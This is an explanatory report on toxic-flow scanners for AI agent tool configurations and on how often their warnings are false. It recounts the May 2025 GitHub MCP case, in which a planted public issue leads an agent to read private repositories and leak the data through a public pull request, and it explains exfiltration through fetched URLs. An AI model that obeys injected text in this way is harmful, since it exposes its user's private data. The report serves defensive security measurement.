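# False positives, alert fatigue and triage in toxic-flow scanners for agent configurations

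## What is a toxic flow, and when is a warning about one false?

A toxic flow is a combination of tools, each harmless alone, that an attacker could use to make an AI agent leak private data or do damage. A toxic-flow scanner is a program that checks which tools a developer has connected to an agent and warns about such combinations. The term dates from May 2025, when researchers at Invariant Labs, a security company, used it for an attack they had built against GitHub's tools for AI agents. By July 2025, Invariant Labs was the research division of Snyk, a security vendor that now publishes a toxic-flow scanner.

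A toxic-flow warning describes something that could happen. It may be wrong about the tools, or right about the tools but wrong about the particular machine. It may also be correct but useless to the developer who reads it. Any of these can be called a "false positive", so a count of false positives means little unless the reader knows which cases it includes.

### Agents, tools and injected instructions

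An AI agent here is a language model running inside a program that lets it act. The model writes a request for an operation, and the program performs it and returns the result to the model as text. The operations the model can request are the agent's tools, such as reading a file or posting a comment on a website. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Under MCP, a separate program called an MCP server offers a list of tools, each with a tool description, which consists of text and an input schema that set out what the tool does. To let an agent work with GitHub, the site where programmers store and discuss code, a developer adds GitHub's MCP server to a settings file and gives the server access to an account. Such files, with the servers, skills and permissions listed in them, make up the agent configuration.

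Agents are vulnerable to planted instructions because a language model receives everything as one stream of text. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) explains that the user's request and the contents of a web page end up in the same sequence, and that models cannot reliably weigh an instruction by where it came from. Anyone who can write something the agent will read can therefore try to give it orders, which is called indirect prompt injection. It does not work every time, since the same model may respond differently to the same text on two runs. This does not reassure Willison, because an attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways, and he regards a filter that catches 95% of attacks as a failure by the standards of web security.

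### The GitHub case of May 2025

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, gives the model example. A user has connected Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, to GitHub's MCP server. The user's GitHub account has some private repositories and a public one, where anyone can open an issue (a bug report or request). In the demonstration, the public repository contained a simple Pac-Man game.

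The attacker opens an issue on the game's public repository. Willison quotes part of it in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a note on the case. In the quoted text, the attacker complains that the project's author deserves more recognition and asks for someone to read the README file of all the author's repositories and add a chapter. Nothing happens until the user gives the agent an ordinary task, such as looking at the repository's open issues. The agent reads the malicious issue and follows its instructions. It reads the private repositories and opens a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public one, where anyone, including the attacker, can read it. In the demonstration, which used Claude 4 Opus, the pull request revealed the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

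By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, so an attentive user could have stopped this. Invariant Labs states that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, but gives no figure. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* describes this only as the researchers' suspicion.

No component in the chain malfunctioned. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* notes that the attack needs no bug in the server, which works on the user's own account and so can reach the user's private data. Invariant Labs concludes that GitHub could not fix the problem with a patch to the server alone. The researchers owned the repositories, wrote the issue and typed the request, so the case shows that the attack works in a plausible configuration, but it is not a record of an attack on a stranger. According to MCP.Directory's *GitLost*, Noma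 Security disclosed a similar weakness in GitHub's newer Agentic Workflows in July 2026: an ordinary-looking public issue could make them leak the contents of private repositories.

### Two definitions and the lethal trifecta

Invariant Labs' scanner, first called MCP-scan, gives each kind of finding a code. The company's *Issue Code Reference* lists two codes for toxic flows.

TF001, the data leak toxic flow, needs three components. The first is an untrusted-content tool, whose output an outsider can write, typically a tool that fetches web pages. The second is a private-data tool, such as one that reads files on the user's machine. The third is a public sink, a tool that can send information somewhere the attacker can read it, for example by writing to a public repository or sending a WhatsApp message. The attack starts when the agent uses the untrusted-content tool for an unrelated task.

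TF002, the destructive toxic flow, needs only two kinds of tool: one that brings in untrusted content and one that can do something irreversible, like deleting a file or sending money. The action itself does the harm, so no information has to get back to the attacker.

One tool may fill several roles. For example, a tool that reads issues from both public and private repositories is both an untrusted-content tool and a private-data tool. The reference also separates toxic flows from the findings it calls "issues" and "warnings". It advises users to fix issues as soon as possible and to keep an eye on warnings, but gives no such advice about urgency for toxic flows.

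TF001 restates what Willison named the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. Willison had already applied the phrase to the GitHub case in May, before setting it out at length in June 2025. His third element is somewhat wider than a public sink, because a loaded image or a link that the user clicks can also carry data out. An agent program that displays images from the web might therefore complete the trifecta even if none of its listed tools is a sink, and a scanner that checks only tools would miss it.

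The code host GitLab changes the elements in a different way. In its *Security threats in agentic systems*, the first element includes the power to modify systems, which covers the destructive case, and the third is action without human approval. By that definition, an agent whose user approves every step falls outside the trifecta, even if it has the same tools as one that acts without approval. But when GitLab compares its own products, it returns to external communication as the third element, and it counts the full trifecta as present in settings where safety depends mainly on a person approving actions.

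The definitions also differ on what a toxic flow is. The issue-code reference defines it as a set of tools, which exists as soon as someone has installed them. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* defines it as a sequence of actions, running from the attacker's instructions to sensitive data to a way to send that data out. A machine can have the tools even if the sequence could never be completed there, and much of the disagreement about false warnings is about which of the two a warning is supposed to describe.

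The scanner's issue codes may not last. TypingMind's *Snyk Agent Scan*, a copy of the scanner's documentation, marks the version that prints them for deprecation and describes a successor that reports scored risks instead. Snyk's *Agent Supply Chain Security* sets out a related scheme for its enterprise product, which scores each MCP server from 0 to 1,000 on untrusted content, private data and destructive capabilities, among other things. It lists no score for public sinks or for combinations, so anyone looking for a TF001 there has to work out the combination themselves.

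### Four states of a path

In this report, a path is one combination of an untrusted-content tool, a private-data tool and a public sink. For example, a scanner might report that the GitHub server's issue reader, file reader and pull-request tool together form a TF001. That path is then *flagged*, which shows only that the tools matched the scanner's rules, however the scanner labels them.

The path is *correctly labelled* if the three tools have the roles the scanner gave them, meaning that outsiders can write the text the issue reader returns, the file reader can return something private, and the pull-request tool can put text where an outsider will see it. A reviewer can usually check this from the tools' documentation, without attempting an attack.

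A flow is *exploitable here* if an attack can succeed in this developer's configuration, with its repositories, account and approval settings. Checking this requires knowledge of the machine and often a trial attack. Injection works on some runs and fails on others, so "can succeed" means that the attack succeeds on some runs.

A toxic flow is *exploited* if someone has used it against the developer. Any evidence of this would be in logs or in a pull request that nobody remembers asking for.

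An exploited path must have been exploitable, and an exploitable path must have tools that can play the three roles. But a path can be exploitable, or already exploited, without any scanner flagging it.

### How a warning can be false or useless

The simplest false warnings come from wrong labels. For example, a tool called `send_report` might only save a file to a folder on the developer's own disk. A scanner that relies on the tool's name may label it a public sink and warn of a leak, even though the tool doesn't send the data anywhere.

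In other cases the labels are right, but something in the configuration blocks the path. GitHub (2025) announced a Lockdown mode for its MCP server in December. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* explains that, with the mode on, the server shows material in a public repository only if it comes from users with push access, meaning people who may change the code. A stranger's issue therefore never reaches the agent. The issue reader is still a tool for reading what outsiders write, so a scanner that relies only on the tool's description would still flag the path.

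Blocks can also depend on where the agent runs, or cover only part of what an attacker wants. GitLab judges that sandboxing and scope limits break the trifecta for agents in its remote environment, while agents in a developer's own editor have unrestricted network access. In August, GitHub (2025) described a check for secrets, such as access tokens, in tool calls that involve public repositories. The check blocks token leaks, but it would presumably have let through the salary in the Pac-Man demonstration, which is not a credential.

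Human approval is harder to classify. Two developers with identical files face different risks if one reads each request before confirming it and the other has clicked "Always Allow", but a scanner that checks only the list of tools cannot tell them apart. A study's results can therefore depend on whether it counts approval as a block.

A third kind of warning is accurate but concerns a risk the user knowingly accepts. A student whose private repositories hold only old coursework may read the TF001 warning, agree with it, and keep the GitHub server because it is useful. A user can whitelist a tool so that the scanner shows it in green even if the scan detects issues, but this does not remove the path.

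The last is a correct warning that nobody acts on. For example, a developer with a release due that afternoon sees the TF001, believes it, closes the terminal and never returns to the warning.

Only the first two of these, the wrong label and the blocked path, are *false positives*, which are warnings about something that is not exploitable. An *effective false positive* is a warning on which the user takes no action, whether or not it was correct. This includes the busy developer's case and, if action means changing the configuration, the student's as well. Conversely, a false positive is not an effective false positive if a cautious developer removes a tool because of it.

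### Precision and recall

*Precision* is the share of warnings that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real problems that get a warning. Both depend on how correctness is tested. Suppose a scan produces 20 warnings, each about one path. A reviewer checks the labels and then tries an attack on every path.

| Test of a correct warning | Warnings that pass | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| The labels are right | 16 of 20 | 80% |
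| An attack can succeed in this configuration | 6 of 20 | 30% |

People who review these tools disagree about whether correct labels are enough to make a warning a true finding, and any precision figure depends on the answer. The same scan can therefore have different false positive rates. If a developer changes something in response to only 3 of 20 warnings, the other 17, or 85%, are effective false positives, even though some of them describe attacks that would work.

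Calculating recall also requires counting the problems the scanner missed. Suppose the configuration has 8 exploitable paths and the scanner flagged 6 of them. Its recall is 6 out of 8, or 75%. If the vendor then tightens the rules so that the scanner reports only 10 paths, 5 of them exploitable, precision on the stricter test rises from 30% to 50%. Recall falls from 75% to 62.5% because the scanner misses one more exploitable path.

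Recall is much harder to measure than precision. A reviewer with enough patience can work out precision from the scanner's output, but counting the paths the scanner missed requires searching the whole configuration by some other method.

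## How does a scanner turn a configuration into warnings?

Snyk Agent Scan, formerly Invariant Labs' MCP-scan, lists the tools an agent could use, assigns each tool its roles, and looks for combinations of roles that make a toxic flow. It doesn't run the agent or try an attack, so each warning is a prediction. If a tool is missing from the list or has the wrong role, the error carries through to the warnings.

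### Collecting the tools

The scan starts with agent programs' settings files. GearScope, a site that reviews developer tools, tried version 0.5.4 of the scanner in May 2026 and found a built-in list of 13 agent programs, with the usual location of each one's files on macOS, Linux and Windows. According to TypingMind's copy of the documentation, the scanner finds the MCP servers in a user's own settings for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, but not those in project or extension settings.

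A settings file records how to reach a server, but usually not which tools the server offers. For a local server, it contains a command that starts a program on the user's machine, and for a remote server, it contains a web address. Agent Scan therefore runs the command or connects to the address, then requests the list of tools. Running the command executes whatever someone wrote in the file, so the documentation recommends scanning unfamiliar configurations inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where a hostile program can do little harm.

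In an interactive scan, the user approves or declines each server before the scanner contacts it. A background scan contacts remote servers without approval and skips local ones unless a flag allows them. By default, the scanner also stops waiting for a server after ten seconds. Two scans of the same machine can therefore produce different tool lists, even if nobody has changed the configuration.

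Snyk's enterprise product, Evo, never starts local servers. Snyk matches them against a catalogue of servers it has already assessed, and contacts only remote servers directly. A local server that is not in the catalogue appears as "Discovery only", with no risk assessment, so a lack of warnings is not evidence that it is safe.

### Labelling the tools

Agent Scan receives a name, a description and an input schema for each tool. It checks some of this locally and sends the material to an analysis service hosted by Snyk. According to TypingMind, the service receives details of the agent program, the server configurations, the tool names and descriptions, and the text of any skills, which are folders of instructions that an agent loads for particular jobs. The scanner removes secrets before sending this material, and it does not store the contents or results of tool calls. A description can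 show that a tool reads files on GitHub, but not which repositories the user's account can open or whether they contain anything private.

Some checks don't require understanding what a tool does. Invariant Labs' reference lists warning W001 for descriptions that contain a word such as "ignore", "crucial" or "important", and W003 for descriptions that have changed. Assigning roles to tools is harder, because the service has to work out that `get_issue` returns text that strangers can write, even though the tool may be described only as getting an issue.

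The code of the scanner that runs on the user's machine is public, but the labelling happens on Snyk's servers, and how it works is not public. GearScope found no way to run the analysis locally, and the scan would not start without a Snyk access token. The reviewer had no token and no MCP servers on the test machine, and tested only how the tool discovers and reads files. The review still credits the tool with finding real vulnerabilities.

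According to Rubinlake's *Agent Scan*, Snyk describes its analysis of skills as a mix of language models acting as judges and deterministic rules, which always give the same answer for the same input. skills.sh's *Security Audit* (2026) shows the result for one skill, which helps an agent scan source code for security problems. Snyk gave it the code W011, for exposure to untrusted third-party content, with medium severity and the note "high risk: 0.80". The written reason is that the skill directs the agent to public repositories and vulnerability databases, and the agent acts on what it reads there. The audit does not explain what the 0.80 measures or how a "high" risk became a medium severity. It also does not show that Snyk labels MCP tools the same way.

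### Toxic flow analysis

Invariant Labs (2025) published the method behind the combinations, toxic flow analysis, in July, with a preview in MCP-scan. Programmers decide in advance which operations an ordinary program can perform and in what order, but an agent picks each tool as it runs, based on the user's request and what it has just read. Since any combination of tools might occur, Invariant Labs concludes that a security assessment must consider every possible subset of the tools (the power set). A configuration with *n* tools has 2ⁿ subsets, so 7 tools give 128 and 20 tools give more than a million.

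Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes a method with two steps. The first step builds a flow graph, which models the sequences in which the agent might use its tools. The graph also records tool properties such as how far to trust each tool, how sensitive its data is, and whether it could send data out. The second step identifies the sequences that would break security and scores them.

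The claim about the power set is right about what an agent could do, but a scanner that looks for the data leak flow, TF001, does not have to examine every subset. TF001 requires only that three roles are present. If three tools fill those roles, they still fill them when the user connects a fourth, so adding tools can create flows but never remove one. It is enough to combine each untrusted-content tool with each private-data tool and each public sink. With *u*, *p* and *s* tools in those roles, the number of paths is

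*u* × *p* × *s*.

Each path covers many sequences. The agent might call other tools in between, or it might read the private file for the user before it comes across the attacker's instructions.

Neither publication gives the formula for the score, its scale, or the value at which a sequence triggers a warning. Both describe a hybrid analysis that can combine static information with data from running agents. Such data might show that an agent has never called one of its tools, which would help to judge a path. A command-line scan collects tool descriptions but no history of tool calls, so it supplies only the static half.

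### One configuration with 18 paths

Suppose a developer has connected four servers to an agent: GitHub's, a web fetcher, one that reads files on the developer's machine, and one for a team chat. Among their tools are these seven, with the roles a scanner might give them:

| Tool | What it does | Untrusted content | Private data | Public sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `fetch_url` | Requests a web page | Yes | | Yes |
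| `get_issue` | Reads a GitHub issue | Yes | | |
| `get_file_contents` | Reads a file in a GitHub repository | | Yes | |
| `read_file` | Reads a file on the machine | | Yes | |
| `read_channel` | Reads a chat channel | | Yes | |
| `create_pull_request` | Proposes a change on GitHub | | | Yes |
| `post_message` | Posts in a chat channel | | | Yes |

Two tools bring in untrusted content, three provide private data and three can send data out, so the scanner flags 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 paths. One of them runs from `get_issue` through `read_file` to `post_message`. On this path, a stranger writes an issue that instructs the agent to read a file from the developer's disk and post it in the chat. The path crosses three servers, so someone reviewing any one server alone would not find it.

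`fetch_url` has two roles because a request can send information as well as retrieve it. The agent can add stolen text to the end of a web address on the attacker's site, and the attacker can then read it in the site's log. As a result, three of the 18 paths need only two tools, `fetch_url` and one private-data tool. `fetch_url` is in 12 of the 18 paths, so removing it leaves 1 × 3 × 2 = 6.

A single label can change the total substantially. If outsiders can write in the chat channel, `read_channel` also brings in untrusted content, and the count rises to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If outsiders cannot read anything `post_message` posts, its label as a way to send data out is wrong, and six of the 18 warnings are false. If the chat server takes longer than ten seconds to respond, the scanner misses both chat tools and reports 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths, although the agent may still be able to use all seven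 tools. None of these counts shows that an attacker could complete a path.

A scanner that finds 18 paths could print a single TF001 warning that names all seven tools. A reviewer who found that `post_message` is harmless would then have to decide whether the whole warning is wrong, partly wrong or still correct. With 18 separate warnings, the reviewer could mark the six that involve `post_message` as false.

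### What became of TF001 and TF002

Snyk changed how it reports toxic flows during 2026. In May, GearScope listed toxic flows in version 0.5.4 under the codes W015 to W020, without explaining them. The documentation for the 0.5 series mentions only E and W codes for security findings and X codes for failures, so the TF prefix has gone. Six codes have replaced two, perhaps because Snyk split the flows more finely, or because each code marks one ingredient of a flow, such as exposure to untrusted content.

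Version 0.6.0, which reports scored risks instead of issue codes, came out in August 2026, according to the package index Ecosyste.ms. Snyk made the same change to the scan in its general command-line program and told users to update any scripts that process the output. The summary of the new indicators in TypingMind's copy covers prompt injection, exposure to untrusted or private data, destructive capabilities and malicious skills. It includes both ingredients of a destructive flow and two of the three ingredients of a data leak, but like Evo's scores, it leaves out public sinks and combinations of tools.

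The current version therefore no longer uses the codes TF001 and TF002, and the summary gives no new names for them. Snyk's separate risk reference may describe combinations in more detail, and the analysis service may still use them to calculate a score. TypingMind's installation example still includes the `--full-toxic-flows` option, but the list of common options on the same page does not. The definition of TF001 is still useful for counting paths, whichever code a scanner prints.

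The change makes scans hard to compare over time. The two series use different versions of the analysis service, one dated September 2025 and the other July 2026, so the same configuration could produce different findings on the same day. The usual command also downloads the latest release each time. ClawHub's *Snyk Skill Scanner* (2026), an audit of a skill that runs Agent Scan, notes that the command may therefore run a newer version than the one a user reviewed. A team whose warnings fell between July and September should check the version number before concluding that its configurations became safer.

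### Four kinds of evidence

Scanners use different kinds of evidence, and this limits which false warnings each can avoid. Agent Scan's command-line version relies mainly on tool descriptions, so it can assess a remote server whose source code is secret. It is also well placed to catch a hostile description, which is an attack in itself. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) explain in *MCP-DPT* that names, descriptions and schemas enter the model's context and influence its choice of tools before any tool has run. But the server's author writes the description and may omit details that matter for a toxic flow. In the earlier `send_report` example, a scanner can't tell whether the tool is a public sink from a description that doesn't mention where the report goes.

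Source code could show what role a tool plays, because a reviewer can follow the data to a file or a network request. Evo examines the code of local servers when it is available, but apparently not to work out tools' roles. Snyk says this part of the assessment covers code quality, maintenance and dependencies, meaning the outside packages the server relies on. The scores that correspond to tool roles come under a separate heading, server behaviour, and Snyk bases them on the instructions and tool descriptions the server sends to agents.

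Live probing means running the system and attacking it. GearScope names Promptfoo, a framework for testing applications built on language models, which includes injection tests and red-teaming (simulated attacks) but focuses less on MCP. If a probe gets a planted file out of a test setup, the path works there. A failed probe is weaker evidence, since the same injection may work on the next run. Agent Scan also starts servers, but only to get their tool lists, so it does not do live probing.

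Fixed rules look for known patterns. NVIDIA's SkillSpector seems to fit this description, although it checks skills and not MCP servers. ClawHub lists its patterns, which include hidden instructions, sending data to outside addresses, and collecting environment variables, where programs often keep credentials. A user can inspect a fixed rule and will get the same result every time. But fixed rules can also flag harmless text. For example, an honest author can set off Agent Scan's W001 by writing that a parameter is "important".

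Some tools combine several kinds of evidence. *agent-bom*, a scanner that can run entirely on the user's machine, draws a graph linking the agent to its servers, their tools, the packages behind them and the credentials they hold. Credentials affect toxic flows because they determine what a tool can reach. For example, `get_file_contents` can't read private GitHub repositories if its token only grants access to public ones, regardless of how the tool is described.

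Even a graph of this kind may lack the approval settings, which belong to the host, the program that runs the model and carries out its tool calls. Rostamzadeh and colleagues sorted defences for MCP by the part of the system that must enforce them, and found that most protect tools, with persistent gaps at the host. The host has the tool schemas, the model's proposed call and the current state of the system, so it could block a path that a scanner can only flag.

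## How often do reviewers confirm what scanners flag?

An, Wu and colleagues at Fudan University ran eight scanners on 37,288 working MCP servers, and reviewers checked a sample of the alerts by hand (*Rethinking MCP Security*, July 2026). On average, the reviewers confirmed 45.53% of a scanner's sampled alerts. For Agent Scan, the only one of the eight with toxic-flow codes, they confirmed 22 of 78, or 28.21%.

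The 28% figure combines toxic-flow warnings with Agent Scan's other codes and comes from scans of one server at a time, so it does not measure the precision of toxic-flow warnings. It also depends on a strict definition under which a tool's capabilities alone do not make an alert correct.

### Building MCPZoo

An and colleagues built their collection, MCPZoo, from 156,842 entries in ten public sources, including directories of MCP servers and the package registries npm and PyPI. Removing duplicate repositories and projects that were not MCP servers left 64,611. Language-model agents then tried up to five times to start each server in a container, an isolated environment with its own software. A server counted as working only if it completed MCP's opening exchange and returned a valid list of its tools, and 37,288 did. Two researchers checked 70 of these and agreed that all 70 worked.

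This filter probably removed many of the servers that matter most for toxic flows. Outside dependencies, including credentials, caused 63.6% of the failures. One Google Workspace server could not run without valid login tokens, and a server like that gives an agent the private data that a data leak flow (TF001) requires. When a test needed credentials, the researchers used test keys or empty placeholders, so a tool in MCPZoo that reads private data may have had none to return.

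The team ran every scanner with its default settings. Agent Scan depends on Snyk's hosted service, which can refuse requests when too many arrive, and it analysed 33,107 servers. Of the 37,288 servers, 96.89% were flagged by at least one scanner and none by all eight. Both results follow largely from the choice of scanners. Ant Group's MCPScan alone flagged 80% of servers, and adding more scanners can only raise the share with at least one flag. MCPSafetyScanner flagged only 176 servers, so all eight could not have agreed on more than that.

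### What the reviewers confirmed

To test precision, An and colleagues drew 100 servers that at least one scanner had flagged, balancing the sample across scanners and risk categories so that the noisiest scanners would not dominate it. Two reviewers independently examined the scanner's evidence, the source code and what the running server returned, and tried the relevant tool call where possible. They counted an alert as correct only if the evidence showed a concrete vulnerable behaviour or a "reachable unsafe data or control flow". They rejected alerts based only on a broad capability, suspicious wording or a model's unverifiable inference. The two reviewers agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.87 out of a maximum of 1. A third reviewer settled the remaining cases.

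The results table lists Tencent's scanner, A.I.G, in two rows because it has two modes. The last column comes from a separate test on servers with known vulnerabilities. MCPScan and MCP-Scanner are different products from Agent Scan, which used to be called MCP-scan.

| Scanner | Main evidence | Servers flagged | Alerts confirmed | Precision | Known vulnerable servers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
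| Agent Scan (Snyk) | Tool descriptions | 46% | 22 of 78 | 28% | 16 of 32 |
| A.I.G, static (Tencent) | Source code | 43% | 49 of 86 | 57% | 16 of 34 |
| A.I.G, dynamic (Tencent) | Results of tool calls | 61% | 13 of 125 | 10% | 2 of 34 |
| MCP-Scanner (Cisco) | Tool descriptions | 27% | 17 of 69 | 25% | 7 of 33 |
| MCPScan (Ant Group) | Source code and descriptions | 80% | 56 of 123 | 46% | 26 of 35 |
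| MCPSafetyScanner | Tool calls and outside sources | 0.5% | 57 of 77 | 74% | 0 of 26 |
| mcp-gateway (Lasso Security) | Public metadata and descriptions | 3% | 31 of 32 | 97% | 0 of 35 |
| nova-proximity | Descriptions, prompts, resources | 9% | 19 of 36 | 53% | 0 of 4 |
| mcp-armor (Aira Security) | Descriptions, prompts, resources | 41% | 12 of 59 | 20% | 4 of 21 |

The headline 45.53% is the plain average of the nine scanners' precision figures, so mcp-gateway, which flagged 971 servers, counts as much as MCPScan, which flagged 28,220. Across all nine scanners, reviewers confirmed 276 of the 685 alerts they checked, or 40%. Weighting each scanner's precision by the number of servers it flagged gives about 34%. This is a rough guide to what a user would see in practice, because the noisy scanners produce most of the alerts.

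Three scanners had relatively high precision because they flagged very little, and they caught none of the known vulnerable servers. Ant Group's MCPScan caught the most, 26 of 35, but reviewers rejected more than half of its alerts. Scanners that read source code generally did better than those that relied on descriptions. An and colleagues attribute much of the difference to description-based scanners flagging capabilities as vulnerabilities.

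### How firm is the 28%?

With only 78 alerts, the estimated share that reviewers confirmed has a wide margin of error. If the alerts were independent draws, a 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) would run from about 19% to 39%. Even the upper end is below half, so the finding that reviewers rejected most of Agent Scan's alerts is unlikely to be due to sampling chance.

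However, the alerts are probably not independent. The 685 alerts came from only 100 servers, and reviewers are likely to confirm both or reject both when two alerts concern the same server. If the 78 Agent Scan alerts contained only as much information as 39 independent ones, the interval would widen to roughly 17% to 44%.

An and colleagues classed the other 56 alerts as "false positives or unverifiable" without reporting how many fell into each group. An alert that reviewers could not verify may still describe a real problem, especially in a test environment without real accounts. Agent Scan's 28% precision therefore does not show that 72% of its alerts are wrong.

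### Toxic flows inside the 28%

To compare scanners, An and colleagues sorted the scanners' labels into shared categories, which they list in an appendix. They put TF001 under Data Leakage and TF002, the destructive toxic flow, under Command Execution. Agent Scan has no other codes in either category, so its figures for these categories count only toxic flows. It reported TF001 on 19.74% of the servers it analysed, or about 6,500, and TF002 on 30.86%, or about 10,200. Snyk has since dropped both codes, so the 28% figure describes an older release and an older analysis service.

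The categories fit toxic flows poorly. The paper defines Data Leakage as disclosing secrets, such as keys and passwords, that are written into source code or configuration files, whereas a TF001 concerns a combination of benign tools. Command Execution covers an attacker manipulating an agent into running arbitrary commands or code, but a TF002 may involve only a tool that deletes a file or sends money.

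An and colleagues do not give precision for each code, but the category figures allow a rough bound. Toxic flows account for about two thirds of Agent Scan's flags when each server counts once per category. If the 78 sampled alerts had the same mix, about 53 of them were toxic-flow warnings. Precision for toxic flows on the reviewers' test would then be between zero, if none of the 22 confirmed alerts were toxic-flow warnings, and just over 40%, if all of them were. A different mix in the sample could shift both bounds a little.

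Scanning servers one at a time also misses most of the paths a developer would face. The four-server configuration in the previous section has 18 paths, but scanning each server separately would find only one, because only the GitHub server has an untrusted-content tool, a private-data tool and a public sink of its own. The other 17 paths need tools from two or three servers. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) comes closer to what a toxic-flow warning describes, because it covers 12,230 tools from 1,360 servers as possible parts of an attack that chains tools together.

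The MCPZoo results don't show whether reviewers would confirm more or less than 28% of warnings about paths that cross servers. More servers mean more chances for a wrong label, but some of the flows that matter most exist only across servers.

### Missed vulnerabilities and disagreement between scanners

Measuring recall requires a list of real problems. An and colleagues built theirs from CVEs, entries in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. They found 10 that affected 38 MCPZoo servers and compared download dates with fix dates to check that their copies were likely still vulnerable. The scanners' average recall was 24.17%. Agent Scan caught 16 of the 32 affected servers counted in its score, or 50%.

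That 50% may be little better than chance. Agent Scan flagged 46% of the servers it analysed, so a scanner that flagged servers at random at that rate would have caught about 15 of the 32. An and colleagues do not state whether any alert counted as a detection or only one in the matching category. If only matching alerts counted, chance would give a lower number, perhaps 10. The set is also less varied than it appears, because single vulnerabilities account for up to 14 servers each, and copies of the same code tend to get the same result.

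More importantly, the CVE list contains no toxic flows. Eight of its ten entries are command injection (slipping a command into input that a program passes to the operating system), code execution or prompt injection, and two are credential leaks. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a similar mix in the 24 records about MCP that it keeps from an initial 119 CVE records. Most involve command injection, path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) or remote code execution. These are all patchable defects. The GitHub attack of May 2025 needed no defect in the server, so a list of defects is a poor place to look for toxic flows. Agent Scan's score on such a list, even 0% or 100%, would not show whether it finds the toxic flows that matter.

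Another way to check scanners is to ask whether they agree. An and colleagues used Jaccard similarity, the number of servers that both scanners flag divided by the number that at least one flags:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The average similarity over all pairs of scanners was 15.66%. This is partly because scanners flag very different numbers of servers. If one flags 80% of servers and another 0.5%, their similarity cannot exceed 1%, even if the first flags every server the second does. But even the highest similarity, 47.80% between Tencent's dynamic mode and Ant Group's MCPScan, is no better than chance. If two scanners flagged servers at random at rates of 61% and 80%, both would flag about 49% of servers and at least one would flag about 92%, giving a similarity of 53%. The comparison is approximate because the real rates apply to slightly different sets of servers.

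The average overlap within Data Leakage was only 3.36%, but this figure compares different kinds of problems. Agent Scan contributes TF001 to the category, while MCPScan searches for passwords and keys written into the code. A server can easily have one problem and not the other, so low overlap does not show that either scanner is wrong. But a second scanner is of little use to a developer trying to confirm a toxic-flow warning, because it was probably looking for something else.

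### Benign tools flagged as malicious

The warnings in MCPZoo were about servers that might or might not be safe. In *MalTool*, a study of tools with deliberately hidden harmful code, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) instead measured how often scanners flag harmless tools. They collected real tools from three public directories, set aside 4,846 of them, from 1,147 repositories, as benign, and counted a false positive whenever a detector flagged one of those repositories.

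The totals below add up their results for each type of tool. Tencent's A.I.G flagged 432 of the 1,147 repositories, or 38%, and Ant Group's MCPScan flagged 414, or 36%. A combined scanner, which raises an alert if any of six detectors does, flagged 753, or 66%. One of the six, Bandit, a general checker for insecure patterns in Python code, flagged 720 by itself. The combined rate was higher for some tools that developers commonly connect to agents, at 73% for file-system tools and 76% for both development and database tools.

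To check that these tools were harmless, two of the researchers independently inspected a random sample of 200 tools that the combined scanner had flagged. They found no explicit malicious behaviour in any of them. If they missed no malicious tools, this implies with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1.5% of the flagged tools were malicious.

A false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a scanner flags, so subtracting it from 100% doesn't give precision, which is the share of alerts that are correct. When real attacks are rare, a high false positive rate makes precision very low. Suppose 10 repositories in 1,000 are malicious and the combined scanner catches all 10. It would also flag about 650 of the 990 harmless ones, so only 10 of its about 660 alerts, or 1.5%, would be correct.

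This result applies only partly to toxic-flow warnings. Hu and colleagues did not test Agent Scan, and they asked whether a tool's code is malicious. Under their test, a correct TF001 warning about GitHub's own server would count as a false positive, because the server contains no hostile code. The size of the workload does carry over. A broad set of scanners can produce hundreds of alerts on an ordinary collection of tools, even with no attacker present.

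Results for the same product also varied widely between the two studies. Cisco's scanner flagged 27% of servers in MCPZoo but only 7 of the 1,147 benign repositories, or 0.6%. An and colleagues connected it to running servers, where it analysed the tool descriptions with fixed rules and a language model, while Hu and colleagues describe it as a static analysis that also covers the tools' code. The versions, models and collections may also have differed. A scanner's false positive rate is therefore of little use without the settings that produced it.

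Scanners that raise few false alarms can also miss malicious tools. VirusTotal, which combines many commercial antivirus products, raised no false alarms on the benign repositories but missed all 1,300 of the purpose-built malicious tools that Hu and colleagues gave it. Cisco's scanner caught 95 of the 100 tools that send data to a remote address but missed every tool that plants false records in the agent's database.

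In *When MCP Servers Attack*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in Agent Scan, then called MCP-scan. The scanner caught 4 of the 120 malicious MCP servers they generated, or 3%. Only one of their twelve attack categories concerns the names, descriptions and input schemas of tools. Others involve the code that runs when a server starts, the code inside a tool, or the text a tool returns, and a scanner can't judge any of these from a description.

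Agent Scan flagged 46% of ordinary servers in MCPZoo but only 3% of malicious ones in a separate test. The tests used different releases, and a toxic-flow rule needs tools in several roles, which a small server built to demonstrate one attack may not have. Still, the figures suggest that the scanner's alerts depend far more on what a server can do than on whether its author is hostile. Toxic-flow rules are designed to work this way, since the attacker is usually a stranger who never touches the server.

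### Is an exposure a finding?

How bad 28% is depends on what a toxic-flow warning is supposed to mean. The Fudan reviewers required evidence of a vulnerable behaviour or a reachable unsafe flow, not just a broad capability. By contrast, Invariant Labs' issue-code reference defines the warning as correct whenever the tools are present and their roles are right. A defender of toxic-flow analysis can argue that the warning is meant to report this exposure, so reviewers shouldn't require a working attack.

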